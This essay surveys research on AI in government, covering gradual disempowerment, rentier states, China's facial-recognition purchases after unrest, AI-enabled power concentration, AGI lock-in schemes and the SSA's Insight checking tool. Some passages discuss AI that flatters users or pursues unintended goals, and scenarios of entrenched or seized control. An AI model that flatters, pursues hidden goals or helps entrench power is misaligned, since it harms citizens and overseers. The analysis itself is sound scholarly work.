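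A government in the milder condition could score well on almost every measure that governments now publish, such as waiting times, costs and public satisfaction. To detect the condition, a researcher would have to find out whether elections and protests still changed what the government did. That is difficult even without AI, because a policy can survive a change of government by being popular with both parties.

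Kulveit and colleagues expect the checks that the economy, the state and culture place on one another to fail together. Voters could then not rely on the state to fix an economy that had stopped serving people, or on culture to restrain a bad government. Influence between the three can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. The pressures that favour replacing people, such as lower cost and competition with rivals, also operate in all three at once.

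On this argument, solving one problem can also create another. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the AI's owners and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. The state could threaten to stop the payments, and citizens would have no comparable leverage.

The tobacco example supports a weaker claim. It shows that companies can corrupt policy, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising. The point about payments is stronger because it shows how a well-meant policy could remove a source of leverage. But millions of voters who received the same payment would share an unusually clear interest in defending it. Their ability to defend it would depend on whether elections still worked, which is the point in dispute.

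*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate how long this process would take. In Sahoo's model, governments keep moving money and analysts to the most visible crisis until nobody is left who could challenge the machines' decisions. Simulated human capacity passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as registers of contested decisions. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose rather than from observations of any government, so they can't serve as a forecast. The mechanism is plausible on a smaller scale, since an audit office that deals only with emergencies every year will neglect routine inspection.

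### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that states behave worse when they need people less. Rentier states live mainly on oil revenue or other income from outside the domestic tax system. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Political scientists have tested this idea for decades without settling it. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found tentative support for several explanations, including low taxes, spending on patronage and spending on internal security. Because countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much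 longer periods. They found no general tendency for a country to become more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began keeping far more of the profits.

If Andersen and Ross are right, AI profits would loosen a government's dependence on its people most if they came from a few firms that it could easily tax or own, and less if they were spread across many owners who could resist it. Timing also seems to matter, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparative evidence helps explain why some oil-rich autocracies last, but it gives weaker support to the claim that oil destroys existing democracies, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues need to show.

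Oil states have also continued to need officials, police and soldiers, so their history can't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone. The Emirates have oil wealth, no personal income tax and their plan for AI agents, but hereditary rulers governed there before the country had either oil wealth or AI. That makes it hard to attribute the rulers' freedom from elections to either.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

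More direct evidence on AI and political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the contracts then helped the firms develop more AI.

They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They then searched almost three million government procurement contracts for purchases from 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, they compared unrest in one quarter with purchases by public security agencies in the next:

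*purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + quarter(t) + prefecture(i) + controls(i, t) + error(i, t)*

The prefecture term removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter term removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls include local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases then rose by about 0.20 standard deviations (standard error about 0.045). Given the averages and spreads that Beraja and colleagues report, around 18 more unrest events in a quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 of an extra contract. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

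Something else, such as a factory closure, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition three months later. This method gave larger estimates of 0.35 to 0.38. The exact size is uncertain because the procedure splits the data at random. The median estimate across 100 random starting points was 0.24.

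Beraja and colleagues also found that weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already acquired more AI. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result doesn't simply reflect richer or more modern local governments. The firms supplying the AI also benefited. Two years after its first security contract following high unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became roughly three times as likely to start exporting.

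Together, the results describe a self-reinforcing cycle. Unrest leads to purchases, purchases reduce later unrest, and the revenue and data help firms build better products for the authorities to buy next time. The results are also relevant to the loss of officials who can refuse orders. Agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police and shifted their recruitment towards skilled desk jobs. These agencies are far from having no police, but the change is in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

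The local officials studied by Beraja and colleagues were buying AI because they still feared unrest, so the study does not show a government that had stopped needing its people. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Some scholars they cite argue that press reports of local unrest help the central government learn what local officials are hiding from it. If cameras deter protest, Beijing may lose one of its sources of information about those officials.

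### Who gives the orders

The Chinese police bought systems that served the people in charge of them. Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis think systems like these are generally the more likely danger. They accept that most citizens could lose influence, but doubt that everyone would. Their doubt depends on whether AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. If it isn't, a head of government who commands the systems should remain in command.

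In the economic version of this objection, if wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people as long as the law doesn't let AI systems own property. Most people might end up poor while a few became extraordinarily rich, but humans would still control the economy. In the political version, the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would each have a selfish reason to ask an honest AI adviser whether a proposed change would cost them their position. They would not need to care about humanity to reject advice that threatened them. There would also be few enough of them to negotiate a way out of harmful competition.

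Researchers who study how a small group could use AI to seize power start from the same concern as Kulveit and colleagues, that people could no longer constrain their rulers by refusing to cooperate. The leader of a coup has always had to persuade officers to join it and officials to keep the country running afterwards. With enough obedient AI systems, he might need very few of either. Power could also become concentrated gradually without anyone breaking the law, if owners and officials let competition make everyone else unimportant.

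An administration of this kind would be very easy to correct from the top. The minister who had added the postcode condition could remove it in an afternoon, while the families it affected could do nothing. Whether the rule is entrenched depends on who is entitled to change it. The minister would be content with the rule, so it is not entrenched if only his wishes count. In a democracy, however, that right ultimately belongs to voters, and a rule they can no longer remove is entrenched even if one person could delete it at once.

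The two readings also imply different safeguards. Keeping people involved in the economy and in government makes sense if the danger is that nobody will be in control. If the danger is that too few people will be, it makes more sense to require several independent approvals before anyone changes a system, to publish its instructions, and to build it to refuse unlawful orders. The critics add that when AI is trustworthy and more competent than officials, keeping an official at every step could make decisions worse without protecting anybody from the minister.

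Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis reply that the critics assume AI will serve a particular person, but companies and governments build it through processes that no individual controls, and it will serve whatever those processes reward. Prime ministers and chief executives already find that their positions constrain them about as much as they empower them. A government might give its AI instructions that rival factions had fought over for years, and end up with a system that works to expand one ministry. Competition might also penalise leaders who stop to ask for advice, because an organisation that spends a week letting people think a question over may lose to one that lets AI settle it in seconds.

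The defenders also complain that the critics answer each objection by pointing to a different institution. When someone points out that workers will lose their bargaining power, the critics expect the state to redistribute income, and when someone doubts the state, they expect voters or the culture to restrain it. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but they all rely on institutions that would be becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

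This last complaint is fair against anyone who hopes that ordinary citizens will keep their influence. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that some people will keep theirs, because a ruler who controls the AI systems doesn't need voters to restrain anyone. The defenders have not yet explained convincingly, step by step, how a president and the owners of the largest AI companies would lose control against their will if they could all get honest advice. Their best reply is that the advice may not be quite honest. An AI system could be good enough for people to trust and still flatter its users or neglect consequences that take decades to appear. The critics doubt that this partial alignment would last, because developers could set many AI systems to work on correcting it, but that assumes someone notices the fault and thinks it is worth paying to fix.

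The dispute matters less to a family refused housing benefit than to the minister, because both sides accept that the family could lose its means of making a government listen.

### Preserving an institution's goals

When rulers die, their successors usually use the same apparatus for different purposes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could preserve an institution's purposes as well as its apparatus. They think such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

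The first part of their case is about storage. People forget, change their minds and train successors who understand things differently, whereas software can be copied exactly. Suppose that an institution keeps three copies of a file and compares them regularly. If each copy has a probability *p* of getting a given bit wrong between comparisons, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong with probability

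*3p² − 2p³*

With *p* at one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, and with five copies it is about one in a hundred million. Storing the copies in different places helps keep the errors independent, because a single fire or attack is then less likely to damage them all.

A perfectly preserved text can still be misunderstood, as disputes over old constitutions show. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a later article from the research organisation Forethought, describes four steps by which AGI might help prevent this. The founders would align an AGI so that it understood their constitution and aimed to enforce it, and would give it the power to do so. They would store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several locations. From time to time, they or the institution would reload the original and have it check whether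 newer systems, which keep learning, had moved away from the original goals. This would be rather like being able to question a constitution's drafters in every later case.

This would be simplest if an AI system kept its goals in a separate file that didn't change as it learned. Present-day neural networks instead store whatever goals they have in their weights, mixed with everything else. The scheme therefore needs a preserved original as an inspector, which must be able to evaluate systems that may have learned far more than it has.

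In a forum exchange on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a sceptic objected that error-correcting codes do not carry over from one level of a system to another. The objection is limited but seems right. A code can establish that a file hasn't changed, but not that a machine acting on the file still has the effects its makers wanted. The housing office's model could remain identical for fifty years and still misread the new shared leases. Finnveden and colleagues rely on the AGI's intelligence to deal with new circumstances, so their conclusion depends on the assumption that it would do so as its founders intended.

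The scheme also requires an AGI that can maintain its own hardware and defend itself without human help. Its builders must have given it the goals they intended, since copying would preserve the wrong goals just as faithfully. Above all, it must have no serious rivals, because an institution can follow its constitution perfectly and still lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues therefore imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, or that one power already dominates the rest. These conditions are close to those that critics of gradual disempowerment fear, in which a few people command systems that reliably obey them.

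Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this would be technically feasible. The Forethought article does not express much confidence that it will happen, but describes it as likely enough to be worth trying to influence. No current government system comes close to meeting these conditions. An agency whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months has almost the opposite problem, because it can't be sure that this year's system applies the rules as last year's did.

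The same techniques could also preserve a constitution that can be amended. An AGI that enforced fair elections and obeyed their results would let voters correct the government for as long as the AGI lasted. Most of the danger in lock-in therefore depends on what the founders choose to preserve and whether anyone outside their circle has a say in it.

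## The view that AI is one more administrative technology

Some social scientists and computer scientists see AI as the latest in a long series of administrative technologies, such as the census and the filing system, and expect it to bring similar benefits and harms. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an AI system that could understand a constitution and enforce it for millions of years, but these scientists think such scenarios misjudge what AI is. In their view, AI can make a public office much worse, but people will have to correct it in much the same ways they corrected earlier bureaucracies.

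### Technologies for summarising society

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a language model lets people use information that other people have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of it mainly as an intelligent agent. An official who asks a model how to word a refusal is drawing on a vast number of documents that other people wrote, although it may feel like consulting a single adviser. Supporters of this view use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of organising relations between people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies are older examples.

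Supporters of the social-technology view borrow from Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who helped to found AI research and studied how people with limited attention run large organisations. Nobody can take in a whole economy or population, so societies rely on summaries, which supporters call "coarse-grainings". A wheat price condenses what thousands of farmers and buyers know into one number, and a census form reduces a complicated household to a few ticked boxes. Supporters regard a language model as another such summary, made from an enormous collection of text. Because every summary leaves something out, they want researchers to ask who gains from the omissions, who loses, and what the losers can do about it.

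One of their examples comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The historian William Cronon described in *Nature's Metropolis* how the owners of grain elevators, the city's giant warehouses, profited from the system by mixing poor wheat with just enough good wheat to sell the whole batch at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how a technical-looking grading scale was being used to cheat them. In 1871, about fifteen years after the merchants introduced the grades, Illinois politicians responded by putting grain inspection under state officials.

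Supporters of this view also doubt that AI would give a ruler perfect control. Replacing officials with obedient software might do that if officials only passed on orders, but they also have to reconcile conflicting aims. A housing office has to pay families quickly and also prevent fraud, and there is no common unit for comparing a late payment with a fraudulent one. Software can maximise a weighted mixture of the two aims, but someone still has to make the political choice of how much weight to give each.

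Subordinates would also adapt. China's central government has judged provincial officials by their economic growth figures, which led some to inflate the figures. If Beijing relied on AI summaries of local reports instead, local officials could tell their staff to write reports that the AI would summarise favourably. Supporters tentatively guess that governments will find an AI-assisted bureaucracy harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

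This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to run a complex state exactly as its leader wishes. It is less reassuring about a minister who wants to punish districts that voted against him, because he has no conflicting aims to reconcile and needs little local knowledge. A bureaucracy that its leaders can't steer precisely may also be hard for voters to correct.

### Why learned categories are harder to contest

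Someone can see AI as a continuation of bureaucracy without believing it is as easy to challenge. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) builds on "high modernism", the political scientist James Scott's term for sweeping efforts to reorder society by simple, standard categories, which made people easier to tax and govern. Farrell and Fourcade call the use of machine learning for the same kind of sorting "high-tech modernism". Both put people into categories and act on the result, but people respond differently to a category when they know they are in it. They may come to accept it, argue about its boundaries, or organise against it.

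Lending in the United States shows the difference. Until the 1970s, many lenders avoided poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining that anyone could see by looking at a map. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scores that estimated each person's risk separately. Racial disparities persisted but became harder to see and to fight collectively. Machine learning can use even weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. An applicant rejected partly for this reason is unlikely to know it or to find others in the same position. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that people now find it harder to recognise that they share a problem.

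That gives considerable support to Harari's worry about decisions whose grounds nobody can examine. But redlining also shows that a visible rule can survive for a long time. Farrell and Fourcade say that the public often noticed the failures of older bureaucracies and the authorities ignored the complaints. Machine learning makes harmful rules harder to notice, but getting them changed was already difficult.

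Farrell and Fourcade take most of their examples from companies, including Netflix and social media platforms. A public authority usually has to give some reason for refusing a benefit and to allow an appeal, so a family refused a benefit is better placed to contest the decision than a borrower refused a loan. But the family still needs someone to find the pattern across many refusals. ProPublica's journalists did this for COMPAS risk scores, but they had thousands of records and the skill to analyse them. Farrell and Fourcade warn that even specialists are often baffled by systems they designed.

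### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as normal technology* that if AI spreads slowly, institutions will have time to find and repair such problems. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product from it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. A new method can appear suddenly, but the other stages take longer. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too.

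They think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test, as hospitals learned from a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis during testing but didn't help predict new cases.

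Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, limits on what software may access, reversible actions, and automatic stops when something goes wrong. They think that if an official must approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or a cheaper, less careful system replaces it. A housing office could, for example, automatically suspend its model if the share of refusals overturned on appeal doubled within a month. This avoids some of the trouble Niu sees in officials signing drafts they haven't checked, but it would work only if enough families appealed.

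Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that people were using AI less than the headlines suggested comes from an August 2024 survey. It found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but the study estimated that the technology was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Models have become far more capable since, and these figures can't show how quickly public offices are adopting agents in 2026. But faster progress in the models doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect organisations to take a long time to put new AI capabilities to use.

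They applied this reasoning to good news for their own side. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new readers, since a single product is weak evidence about AI's long-run path. That is consistent, but it makes their thesis hard to test within a few years. The Emirates' two-year plan for AI agents may offer an earlier test. If agents were really deciding complex cases by the plan's deadline, that would count against the claim that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, but reaching the target with AI-assisted forms would not.

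Narayanan and Kapoor have given agencies another reason to go slowly. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper they co-wrote proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Errors can be harder to trace and correct when they are inconsistent. Suppose an agent decides 90 per cent of housing cases correctly. If it always fails on shared leases, complaints will form a pattern that leads to the cause. If it has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any case each time it runs, it will get the same case right three times in a row only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A second run could then reverse a family's refusal without anyone learning what had gone wrong.

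The argument from slow adoption is weaker for governments than for the economy as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list shows that simple predictive systems had already spread widely, even though newer methods had not. A single agency can also change how it treats everyone it deals with at once. When the Netherlands automated its speeding fines in 1990, slow adoption elsewhere did not protect Dutch drivers.

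Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. They point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. But they add that companies neglect safety when the harm falls on other people, and that regulation is then needed. A benefits office is in that position, because a family can't take its claim to a competing office and a wrongful refusal may even save the office money. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, public offices need outside rules more than many companies do. Slow adoption gives legislatures time to write those rules, but they still need a reason to do so.

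### AI as part of an institution's structure

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) discuss what such rules should require and who is responsible when an office uses AI. They think "tool" is an inadequate description of AI, because a general-purpose system isn't made for one task and can take several steps without anyone directing each one. But they also reject the idea that an AI system could be responsible for a decision. Bureaucracies can hold officials to account partly because officials dislike losing rank, income or freedom. A developer can program software to react to penalties, but can also remove that reaction the next day. Deleting a faulty program therefore repairs the system without punishing anyone.

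Schmitz and Bryson propose treating AI as part of the institution's structure, like its procedures and records. Procedures affect what officials do, but nobody holds a procedure responsible for the result. If an office acts as though the software had made the decision, it creates what they call an "ethics sink", in which responsibility disappears. They argue that this results from choices about the technology and the organisation, so the people who made them can be blamed for it.

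Schmitz and Bryson require clear lines of accountability and verification by staff, both of which Hartzog and Silbey expected to give way under pressure. Schmitz and Bryson also require that AI damage neither of the two purposes they give to bureaucracy, which are carrying out the law faithfully and keeping the state capable over the long term. To meet the accountability condition, the housing office would have to name someone who answers for its model's refusals and give her the power to suspend the model. Without that power, she would be what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine she couldn't control.

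The condition about verification is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They say that officials don't need to know how a model works internally, just as they don't know how a colleague's brain works. If software marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that such checking is always possible as long as people can read the laws and decisions. But an official can understand a decision without being able to check it. An official who receives the message "high risk of fraud" may find nothing in the family's file that would show whether it is true. Only a test on many similar cases could show how often such warnings are right.

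Schmitz and Bryson admit that good results are not guaranteed, but their framework would give a court or legislature something definite to ask for. It would leave the tax authority in Hartzog and Silbey's example no excuse for issuing a bill it couldn't explain.

### Recording judgement and replacing it

All these writers play down how much AI differs from earlier bureaucracy, but none has to claim that AI is harmless. Older administrative summaries have contributed to catastrophes. Under Mao, Chinese provinces reported exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Calling AI normal also does not settle what the law should do about its present harms. According to a review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

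The best objection to treating AI like forms and files is that AI can replace an official's judgement, whereas a file records it. For example, a caseworker might have seen that the housing office's new shared leases called for a revised rule, but the model could not. Supporters of the social-technology view largely accept this objection. They note that developers fit statistical models to perform well on average, which usually means performing worse on rare cases. Software that summarises letters from the public may identify the common complaints but miss the one letter about a problem nobody had noticed. But they reply that older bureaucracies also overlook things, so researchers should compare what each system misses.

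Schmitz and Bryson concede more to the critics, because they think more powerful information processing threatens the variety of moral outlooks among officials and can't replace it. Officials correct one another partly because their outlooks differ. One may question an instruction that another would have followed, or report an abuse that others had ignored. Schmitz and Bryson therefore want governments to keep enough officials, with enough independence, to preserve the office's knowledge and cope with a crisis. But governments often buy AI to employ fewer people. An administration that replaced nearly all its officials would fail this test, and Schmitz and Bryson would agree with many of the critics about that case.

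Holders of this view could also reply that software replaced official judgement long before modern AI, as it did with Dutch student grants and traffic fines. That is true, so replacement alone does not make AI new. But the grants and fines involved large numbers of similar cases. Language models can also produce plausible decisions in work too irregular for such software, where an official's ability to notice an odd case matters more.

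A related worry is that AI will change faster than politics can respond. Illinois needed about fifteen years to take over grain inspection, and the grades that farmers complained about were still in use when it did. Campaigners against a faulty model may spend two years proving their case and then learn that the agency replaced the model a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the rate at which organisations adopt AI is what matters, and that this is much slower than the rate of invention.

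Their answer works best before an agency has adopted anything. Once an agency has connected its casework to an outside supplier's model, the supplier may be able to replace that model without the agency reorganising its work again. That would remove most of the obstacles that slowed the original adoption. A legislature could restore some of them by requiring the agency to test each new version on past cases and have a named official approve it before using it to decide new ones.

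## The view that AI can make government easier to correct

Some writers conclude that AI could help governments find and fix mistakes. An agency that tests each new version of a model on past cases may learn more about that model than it has ever known about its own staff. These writers accept that software can repeat an error thousands of times, but they want to compare it with existing offices, where officials contradict one another and often nobody notices.

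### How consistent officials are

The disability programme of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) shows how far human decisions can vary. It pays people whose medical condition prevents them from working and will last at least a year or end in death. State officials make the first decision. An applicant they refuse can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges, then a review by the agency's Appeals Council. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the lifetime value of a successful claim at around $270,000, so a great deal can depend on which judge hears the case.

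In the 2007 fiscal year, about one in five of these judges allowed more than 85 per cent of their cases. Some judges may have had stronger cases, so the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, adjusted for differences between claimants, hearing offices and local economies. In 2017 it estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could still differ by up to 46 percentage points from one judge to another. Most of the cases depend on mental illness or on muscular and skeletal pain, which leaves judges much discretion, as Krent and Morris (2016) note in *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals*. The system is also slow. Between 2008 and 2019, most people who appealed waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 died before they received a final decision.

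Some failures were deliberate. A judge named Daugherty used the agency's computer system to assign a lawyer's cases to himself, then approved them on false medical evidence. Both men pleaded guilty. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in 2020 that the agency then changed the system so that judges could no longer assign themselves cases. In this case, putting a rule into software corrected a process that had relied on the honesty of individual judges.

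The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that the usual complaints about algorithms, that they are complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, apply at least as well to people. The paper uses "algorithm" for any series of steps that leads to a result, including an official's reasoning and an agency's procedures. People can keep only a handful of variables in mind at once, get tired, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and tend to go along with one another in groups. A shorter version of the argument, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), says that public bodies should check that software improves on the process it would replace, but need not guarantee that it is perfect.

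Their point about inspection matters most for correcting mistakes. Suppose a housing office suspects that it treats families from one district unfairly. It can run 10,000 old applications through its model, change only the address on each, and count how many decisions change. It can't do this with a caseworker, who would soon guess the purpose. She can explain a decision, but she may leave out a prejudice she doesn't know she has. A family with one refusal might still find her explanation more useful than the results of 10,000 tests, because they can respond to it.

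Software can also be consistent and wrong. For a group of decisions,

*average squared error = bias² + variance*

Bias here is how far decisions are from the right answer on average, and variance is how much they scatter around their own average. Suppose half of all claims of a certain kind deserve to succeed, and three judges allow 30, 50 and 70 per cent of them. Their average squared error is about 267, which is entirely due to variance. A model that allows 40 per cent in every office has an error of 100, entirely due to bias. By this measure the model is better, and it removes the luck of which judge an applicant gets. But it is too strict in every office, so an auditor who looks for offices with unusual results will find none.

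Disagreement between judges can also reveal a bad rule. If judges split over how to weigh an applicant's own account of her pain, the guidance is probably unclear and the agency can rewrite it. A single model would weigh such accounts the same way every time, so the agency might never learn that the guidance was unclear.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this kind of case for automation the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic about decisions that concern people. Some resistance to automation may be habit. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) report in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people often prefer a human decision-maker even though algorithms are generally better at forecasting or reaching a specified goal. But a benefits law may not specify its goal so precisely. Coglianese and Lai themselves would use machine learning only where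 an agency can define success exactly and has relevant, current data.

There is also a legal difficulty, because under American administrative law agencies are supposed to judge people individually by criteria announced in advance, and to have an intelligible reason for those criteria. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, imagines a model that predicts which shoes people like from the fruit they eat at breakfast. A shop could use that correlation, but an agency would have trouble defending a regulation based on one like it, even if the predictions were good.

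### How safeguards harden

Better software would not necessarily help an office that can't change its own procedures. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explains why sensible rules often become rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. Her main example is a federal information security law that offers about 300 controls, from which each software team is supposed to choose those that suit its project. Agencies routinely make teams implement all 300. Any one of the managers who must approve a launch can stop it. Most of them can't judge which controls matter, and anyone who accepts a shorter list risks blame if something goes wrong. Teams therefore spend months or even years on the checklist and have less time for testing, which makes the software less secure.

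Hiring rules have also worked against their purpose. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in the Pentagon's software, and the team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. The personnel office rejected him because its staff couldn't match the programming tools on his résumé to the wording of the job description. They advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years before reapplying. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened, although the rules were meant to stop people from getting jobs through connections. Merton thought officials came to value a rule above its purpose. The officials Pahlka describes may care about the purpose, but they know that nobody will punish them for following the rule.

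She expected the same thing to happen to the safeguards in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. These included public consultation, studies of the effects on different groups, and a right to appeal against an AI system's decision or opt out of its use. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it is hard to see how anyone could opt out of that. The government's usual procedure for consulting the public on a new rule takes four years on average, by which time the AI would be long out of date. One official had already told health researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out ordinary data analysis, though the agency eventually resolved this.

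President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody will find out how it would have worked over time. Pahlka's examples also can't show how common such failures are. But she predicts the opposite of Hartzog and Silbey, who expect organisations under pressure to weaken their safeguards. Both could happen in the same office, as when the security teams completed every item on the list but did less of the testing it was meant to encourage. An agency could likewise file every evidence bundle Niu wants without anyone reading them.

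Pahlka thinks governments should worry less about how strict their AI rules are and more about whether agencies employ people who understand how the agencies work. In 2020 she worked with California's unemployment office, where only a handful of the 5,000 staff understood individual parts of the computer systems and nobody understood how the parts worked together. The office had spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement. AI may make it cheaper to rewrite old software like this, but someone still has to know what the new version should do.

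Her favourable example is a free tax-filing service that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) built with an in-house team. Ninety per cent of users who answered a survey rated it excellent or above average. The IRS had shown that it could build a good service, but the Trump administration didn't want it and has since ended it.

### Software that checks officials' drafts

The SSA's appeals office built up the kind of expertise Pahlka recommends, partly by keeping quiet about it. When its early requests for staff failed, it freed up time for the effort by making its existing work more efficient. It borrowed a data scientist from another part of the agency and recruited lawyers who knew statistics or computer science.

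Much of its early success did not involve AI. Staff turned the disability rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision and recorded where cases went wrong. Colour-coded charts showed which errors were common in which hearing offices. Nearly all the errors were accidental, probably because judges had adopted shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result. The office improved the judges' training, proposed clearer policies, and made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals. It was able to correct rules as well as individual cases mainly because it had good records and people with the time to study them.

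In 2015 Kurt Glaze, a lawyer at the agency and a co-author of the study, proposed a program called Insight that would check written decisions. When an official clicks a button, the program extracts the findings from the text and looks up facts such as the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records. It then uses written rules and learned models to check for about 30 kinds of problem, such as a regulation that doesn't apply to someone of the claimant's age. It alerts the official but does not decide the claim or recommend a particular remedy. Appeals staff have had it since late 2017 and hearing staff since late 2018. According to Bell, the agency also uses it to identify policies that need clarifying and judges whose decisions are unusual.

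Insight looks for mistakes in drafts that people write. This avoids part of the problem Niu described, in which an official has to find the mistakes in a draft written by software. At the hearing stage, the writers should already know the case, and they can check an alert about someone's age in seconds. They might still become careless about problems they expect the program to catch. A decision can also pass all 30 checks even if the judge has misjudged how much pain the claimant is in.

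The evidence that Insight makes decisions more accurate is thin. The agency's own studies associate it with better work and faster processing. In an early trial it did not slow the work, and a large majority of the staff who answered a survey found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. But these staff had volunteered to use it, so they may have been more careful or enthusiastic than their colleagues. Glaze and colleagues, who include the program's creator and a former deputy head of the appeals office, acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. A stronger test would be to give the program to randomly chosen hearing offices and have reviewers assess decisions without knowing which offices had used it.

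The appeals office was more cautious with a model that predicted which pending claims would succeed. It predicted that judges would allow 10 per cent of the cases, although they usually allowed 2.5 to 3 per cent. The office did not show the predictions to the judges and used them only to move promising claims forward in the queue. A poor prediction could therefore make someone wait longer but could not influence the judge's decision.

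Researchers at Stanford University's RegLab have applied a similar idea to the law. They built a language-model system that searches a legal code for every provision of a given kind. San Francisco's city attorney used it in 2025 to look for outdated reporting requirements, and then proposed legislation to remove them. A lawyer can check each provision the system finds by reading it. Provisions it misses are harder to detect, but a pointless reporting requirement that it overlooks just stays in force. The city's elected supervisors still have to vote on the changes.

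### Half the rulebook

In the same year, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) planned a much larger search. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that DOGE introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. San Francisco was looking for duties that had become pointless, whereas DOGE decided roughly how many rules should go before anyone had examined them, so the total could not reflect how many were mistaken.

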